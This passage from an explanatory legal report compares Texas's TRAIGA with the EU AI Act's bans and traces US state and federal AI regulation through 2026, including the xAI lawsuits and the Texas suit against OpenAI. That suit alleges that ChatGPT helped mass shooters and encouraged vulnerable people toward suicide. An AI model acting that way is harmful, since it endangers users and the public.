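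TRAIGA also amended the consent law, partly in companies' favour. If a start-up scraped photographs of Texans and sold a search engine for faces, the scraping alone would be illegal in the EU. In Texas, the start-up couldn't treat a photograph's presence online as consent, but this rule does not protect people who published the photograph themselves.

Companies can also train AI on biometric data without consent if nobody uses the system to identify specific individuals. A face search engine would not qualify, but it might fall under another exemption, for AI developed or deployed to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, harassment and other illegal activity. If the start-up sold its search engine only to fraud investigators, it might not need consent.

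### Sexual content and the EU's ban on "nudification"

Capriglione's proposed ban on AI systems that produce illegal sexual content went from very broad to very narrow. HB 1709 would have banned any system that "is capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Most image generators can probably do so if a determined user gets around the filters, so the bill might have outlawed them no matter how careful their developers were. By March 2025, the ban applied only to systems developed or deployed "with the sole intent" of producing such material.

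The March bill directed courts to consider a system's marketing and terms of use when judging its "primary purpose", a looser test that fit poorly with "sole intent". Section 552.057 keeps the sole-intent test and drops that guidance. It covers people who develop or distribute a system but not those who only use one, although users can still be prosecuted under the criminal laws it cites. Lawmakers also added a ban, with no sole-intent requirement, on intentionally developing or distributing AI that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child.

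The EU's ban came later and falls between the two Texas versions. European lawmakers agreed on the ban in 2026 after an international outcry over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)).

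The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on realistic AI-generated images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if a system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The recitals suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. A user breaks the ban only by making the material deliberately, so generating a nude by accident does not count. The ban on intimate images also does not cover cartoons or brightening an existing picture.

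An image generator with good filters would be legal under the EU ban and TRAIGA, but perhaps not under HB 1709. A general chatbot that undresses people in photographs whenever a user asks would break the EU ban. It would not violate TRAIGA, because its maker can point to its other uses. Grok, which prompted the EU ban, also has many other uses, so it would almost certainly fall outside the Texas ban.

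Even the maker of an app whose only function is to digitally undress people could try to argue in Texas that it expected users to have consent. The EU recitals address this defence by stating that safeguards for systems intended to produce intimate images should include a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

Providers still have to work out how much protection is "reasonable and adequate". The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

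### What each list leaves out

Texas has no ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school. A Texas employer can use software that guesses from workers' faces whether they are bored, though the employer may need their consent if the software records face geometry. An EU employer can do this only for medical or safety reasons. Texas also has no ban on AI that uses only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. The EU bans this but allows AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

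HB 1709 also lacked these two bans, so the narrowing did not create the gaps. But Capriglione did cut the ban on inferring sensitive traits, such as religion or political opinions, from biometric data. The March bill still defined "sensitive personal attribute", although none of its bans used the term.

The EU has nothing like section 552.055, which forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the "sole intent" of impairing rights under the US Constitution. The section is narrower than it sounds, because most of those rights restrict the government, not private companies. The word "sole" narrows it further. A county that built a system only to remove eligible voters from the rolls because of their politics would violate the section, but a police department whose system violated people's rights could argue that it also aimed to catch criminals.

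The viewpoint ban that lawmakers dropped from HB 149 would have affected far more companies. It would have covered even decisions to demonetise or "de-boost" a user, with exceptions for content such as credible threats and obscenity. Section 552.055 does little to replace it for users banned by a private platform, because the First Amendment generally doesn't bind the platform. Article 5 has no equivalent of the dropped clause either.

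TRAIGA's bans derive partly from Article 5 but do not impose the same limits. The social scoring section contains recognisable EU phrases, yet it does not cover private companies. A company that has already adapted to Article 5 will have relatively little left to do for the Texas bans, mainly checking its biometric consents and confirming that it has not built anything meant to encourage crime. Following only TRAIGA, however, could leave a company in violation of most of Article 5.

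### Fines for banned uses in the EU

The maximum fine for violating Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €700 million for one infringement, while Texas would have to penalize thousands of violations to reach a similar sum.

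The Digital Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems built by the maker of their underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a company ignores the office's orders, the office can impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

Authorities have made little visible use of these powers so far. They have been able to enforce the original bans since 2 August 2025, but none had announced any action about a year after the bans took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The
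 report describes enforcement as scattered among many national bodies. On 3 December 2026, the day after the nudification ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)), though one day is too short to judge the ban.

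## What the narrowing signals for other US states

Texas lawmakers cut HB 1709 down to a list of bans in 2025, and Colorado repealed SB 24-205 a year later. Some lawyers conclude that states are moving away from broad, risk-based AI laws, and others that Texas has given other states a template. Federal pressure may also be driving the narrowing. These explanations overlap, but events since TRAIGA's signing support some better than others.

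### Are broad state laws in retreat?

In March 2025, the month Capriglione refiled his bill, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems that resembled Colorado's act. Colorado's own lawmakers later replaced that act, SB 24-205, with SB 26-189, which passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. A briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), describes the repeal as part of "a national trend of states adopting narrower AI laws".

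The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objected to the replacement on the day Governor Polis signed it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements", the exemption of many industries likely to use automated decisions, and the lack of a right for individuals to sue. SB 24-205 did not let individuals sue either. The new act retains individual rights and anti-discrimination liability, which a defender could cite, but these do not answer the complaint about testing.

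Colorado's new act still regulates automated decisions. DLA Piper considers it broader than its closest equivalent, a set of California privacy regulations. The act and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply only where software "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and they leave out insurance and public benefits. Unlike Colorado's act, they let people opt out of automated decisions, though a company can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human.

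Texas also kept the idea of grading AI by risk, but for its own agencies. SB 1964, another 2025 law, requires the state's technology department to sort government AI systems into tiers, with "heightened scrutiny" for those that autonomously influence consequential decisions, according to Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin. The legislature also restricted automated denials in insurance, required health care providers to review medical records written by AI, and gave social media platforms 48 hours to take down sexual deepfakes after a complaint.

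Other states are also legislating by topic. LawFuel reports that Colorado lawmakers passed separate bills on chatbots, health insurance decisions and mental health professionals' use of AI in the same session as SB 26-189. Connecticut, home of the senator behind the bill that HB 1709 followed, has a 2026 AI law that began to apply on 1 October. Among other things, it requires employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

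Texas and Colorado still regulate AI, but both gave up on a general duty for private companies to look for discrimination in advance and document what they found.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Colorado repealed SB 24-205 five weeks after Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, so the suit is an obvious possible cause. The company filed on 9 April 2026 and made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It argued that the act would force developers to put the state's views on subjects such as racial justice ahead of the truth. It also argued that the act wrote discrimination into law by exempting AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

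The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. In its complaint, the department argues that deployers had to monitor their systems' results, that some disparities between groups will always appear, and that a company afraid of liability will adjust its system until those disparities disappear. By its account, the state would then be pushing companies to treat people differently by race or sex.

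SB 24-205 did not require the employer in the earlier hiring example to lower the bar for women, though the employer might choose to. It could have kept a selection method that it could justify. The department is predicting what a cautious company would do more than interpreting the law's text.

No court has ruled on any of this. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, so it applies to SB 26-189. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The state cannot investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request.

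Mills reports that Weiser scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October. The docket showed no injunction request as of mid-November. If the state adopts the rules just before the 1 January deadline, SB 26-189 will take effect while the pause is still in place, and companies that ignore it in January would probably never be punished for those violations. EPIC notes that the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, so the company would have to challenge the new act in a new complaint.

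The suit probably hastened the repeal but wasn't its main cause. Polis had asked lawmakers to rewrite the act when he signed it in 2024, and they had already postponed it once. LawFuel says the legislature sped up its work on the replacement after the suit.

### Texas as a template

In July 2025, Ferraro and Saber described TRAIGA as a middle path between comprehensive AI laws and rules for single sectors, and suggested that it "may become a model for other jurisdictions". In *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, Driscoll (2026) predicted that other states would take notice if the Justice Department defeated Colorado's law in court and TRAIGA survived. He added that at least a dozen states were considering AI legislation for 2026 and 2027.

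That contest can no longer take place as he described it. Colorado had repealed the law three weeks before his article appeared.

Colorado did not adopt Texas's intent standard when it rewrote its own law, even though its lawmakers wanted a lighter law and Texas had enacted TRAIGA almost a year earlier. The duties Colorado kept apply whatever the company intended. Neither Ferraro and Saber nor Driscoll names a state that has copied TRAIGA, though Ferraro and Saber were writing less than a month after Abbott signed it.

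Like Texas, Minnesota chose a ban, but a much wider one. Its 2026 law prohibits "nudification" technology, which generates a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original image, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued over that law too, presumably because it thought the ban could cover Grok. TRAIGA's ban on sexual deepfakes almost certainly does not cover Grok, because it applies only when producing them is the sole intent. Other states may well find a short list of bans appealing, but the evidence that they will copy the Texas intent standard is weak so far.

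### Pressure from Washington

While Texas lawmakers were finishing TRAIGA, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In his signing message, published with the enacted text, Governor Abbott wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He added that if Congress did bar enforcement, state agencies were to take whatever action was necessary to protect federal funding. Abbott was apparently ready to let TRAIGA go unenforced if enforcing it would cost the state federal money.

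Capriglione opposed the moratorium, telling the IAPP that it was both too vague and too prescriptive, might even stop cities from approving data centres, and would lead to "thousands of court cases". Congress dropped it within weeks. Robert Brown, the Latham & Watkins lawyer who thought Texas might have trimmed TRAIGA to placate Congress, also said that no version of the bill could have survived a moratorium that broad. Trimming the bill could therefore have helped only by persuading Congress not to pass the moratorium, and the largest cuts came too early for that.

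President Trump tried another approach on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, as EPIC's president, Alan Butler, pointed out at the time. The administration still needs a court to strike the law down, Congress to override it, or the state to give in. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers later attempts.

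The Colorado case is the main court challenge to a state AI law, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that it may be the start of a wider litigation campaign. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. The proposal's target was also odd because Colorado had already repealed the act, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

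In Congress, the leading proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, government purchasing or rules for deployers and users.

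On 19 November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of her version.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws generally, and the leading bill is moving in the states' favour. Even if that bill did not set a floor that states could exceed, a state that wanted to revive HB 1709 could probably still require impact assessments, because HB 1709 placed that duty on deployers. The requirement that developers report to deployers would be at greater risk of preemption, because a court might treat it as a rule on risk transparency.

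Federal pressure explains some of the timing in Colorado and Abbott's caution in Texas. States seem to be weighing that pressure, but it did not stop Minnesota and Connecticut from going ahead with new laws in 2026, after the executive order.

### Is TRAIGA safer from a court challenge?

Driscoll writes that the Justice Department's task force is meant to challenge laws that compel companies to alter truthful outputs or test for bias, and that TRAIGA does neither. The equal protection argument against Colorado's law would also be hard to reuse in Texas, because TRAIGA gives companies little reason to adjust their systems to remove disparities and has no exemption for diversity efforts.

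Some of xAI's other arguments would apply more easily to Texas. The company complained that Colorado was regulating businesses outside the state, and TRAIGA applies to anyone who makes a product that Texans use. The Texas bans may also be open to a free speech challenge. Section 552.052 forbids AI intended to encourage crime, but the First Amendment generally protects calls to break the law unless the speaker means to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. If a protest group built a chatbot that urged supporters to block a road next month, the chatbot would be encouraging a crime, but the group would have a strong constitutional defence. A Texas court could avoid the conflict by using TRAIGA's free speech clause to read the ban narrowly.

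The Minnesota case shows that a ban on a single use of AI can also attract a lawsuit. xAI sued on free speech grounds on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The judge refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, and xAI appealed. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But AI Challenge Watch reports that he ruled mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the decision does little to settle whether such bans are constitutional.

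Sidley Austin's lawyers, writing in Chambers, are more cautious than Driscoll. They note that the executive order sets broad standards, so the administration could still challenge Texas laws. They add that the White House's March 2026 legislative framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers, the kind Texas has mostly used against AI companies so far.

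TRAIGA is probably safer from legal challenge than Colorado's SB 24-205 was, partly because it requires so little of companies. A company that owes no reports and faces no investigation has little reason to pay lawyers to fight the law.

### TRAIGA's first year

Driscoll reports that by early June 2026, the attorney general had not sued anyone or won any penalty under TRAIGA. The advisory council had issued no guidance, and no sandbox participants had been announced.

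Attorney General Ken Paxton still pursued AI companies under older laws. In September 2024, he settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold generative AI to Texas hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The company agreed to explain its accuracy figures and to tell customers about known harmful uses. In August 2025, Paxton sent investigative demands to chatbot platforms that he accused of misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools.

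Paxton's largest AI case came on 23 October 2026, when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws. He alleged deceptive claims about safety and a failure to protect young users, according to Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. His office says ChatGPT has helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to take their own lives. OpenAI responded that it had worked with experts to reduce risks, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

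The suicide allegation resembles the conduct that section 552.052 bans, but under TRAIGA the state would have to prove intent and wait for the 60-day cure period to end. Driscoll notes that the state's deceptive trade practices law has a lower standard of proof, so a prosecutor who could use either law has good reason to prefer that one.

Paxton also wants the court to make OpenAI block minors and get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator, according to *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), a Texas Tribune story reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror. HB 1709, which critics attacked as too burdensome, never required outside approval of a model. Texas has dropped the general duties, but an attorney general can still ask a court to impose heavier ones on a single company.

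This gives one elected official wide discretion over whom to pursue. Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was the largest donor behind Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. The same article reports that Texas had taken no action against him over Grok's sexual deepfakes, which California's attorney general was investigating. This shows why critics might worry about leaving enforcement to one office, although it does not prove that the donations influenced the suit.

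TRAIGA investigations depend on complaints from the public, and the act gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to post a complaint form online. A development copy of the office's complaint page from June, Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*, directs complaints about AI systems to the office's privacy form, so the office had at least prepared a way to file them before the deadline. The form asks for the business's name and full address and a detailed description of the problem. Many people could not provide these details, because a private company generally does not have to tell them that it used AI, let alone who built it.

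A separate Texas law also requires a web page for AI complaints. According to Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), that law lets "a person" complain. This wording may help job applicants because it avoids the problem with TRAIGA's definition of "consumer", but a complaint under the separate law might not trigger TRAIGA's investigative power.

### A new attorney general and the 2027 session

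Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the election for Texas attorney general on 3 November 2026 and will take over enforcement of TRAIGA in January. He beat Mayes Middleton and will be the first Democrat to run the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*). As a state senator, Johnson voted for TRAIGA in May 2025, as did every other senator.

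Even without amendments, the Texas attorney general could make the act matter more by responding to complaints with investigative demands to employers and landlords. To win penalties against private companies, however, he would still have to prove intent in most cases.

Lawmakers could change the act itself in 2027. Driscoll predicted that companies would be under the same statute two years from now, but the legislature meets again in January, and members filed more than 1,200 bills on the first day they could, according to *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (Ardary, 2026). An early proposal, House Bill 914 by Representative Suleman Lalani, would require businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, as government agencies already must. It would take effect on 1 September 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to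 Tell You When You're Talking to AI*.

The bill would bring back a small part of HB 1709, the notice to consumers, and extend it to everyday customer service. It would not cover the decisions that HB 1709 mainly addressed. A customer would learn that she was chatting with a machine, but a rental applicant would not learn that software had scored her, because she never interacts with it.
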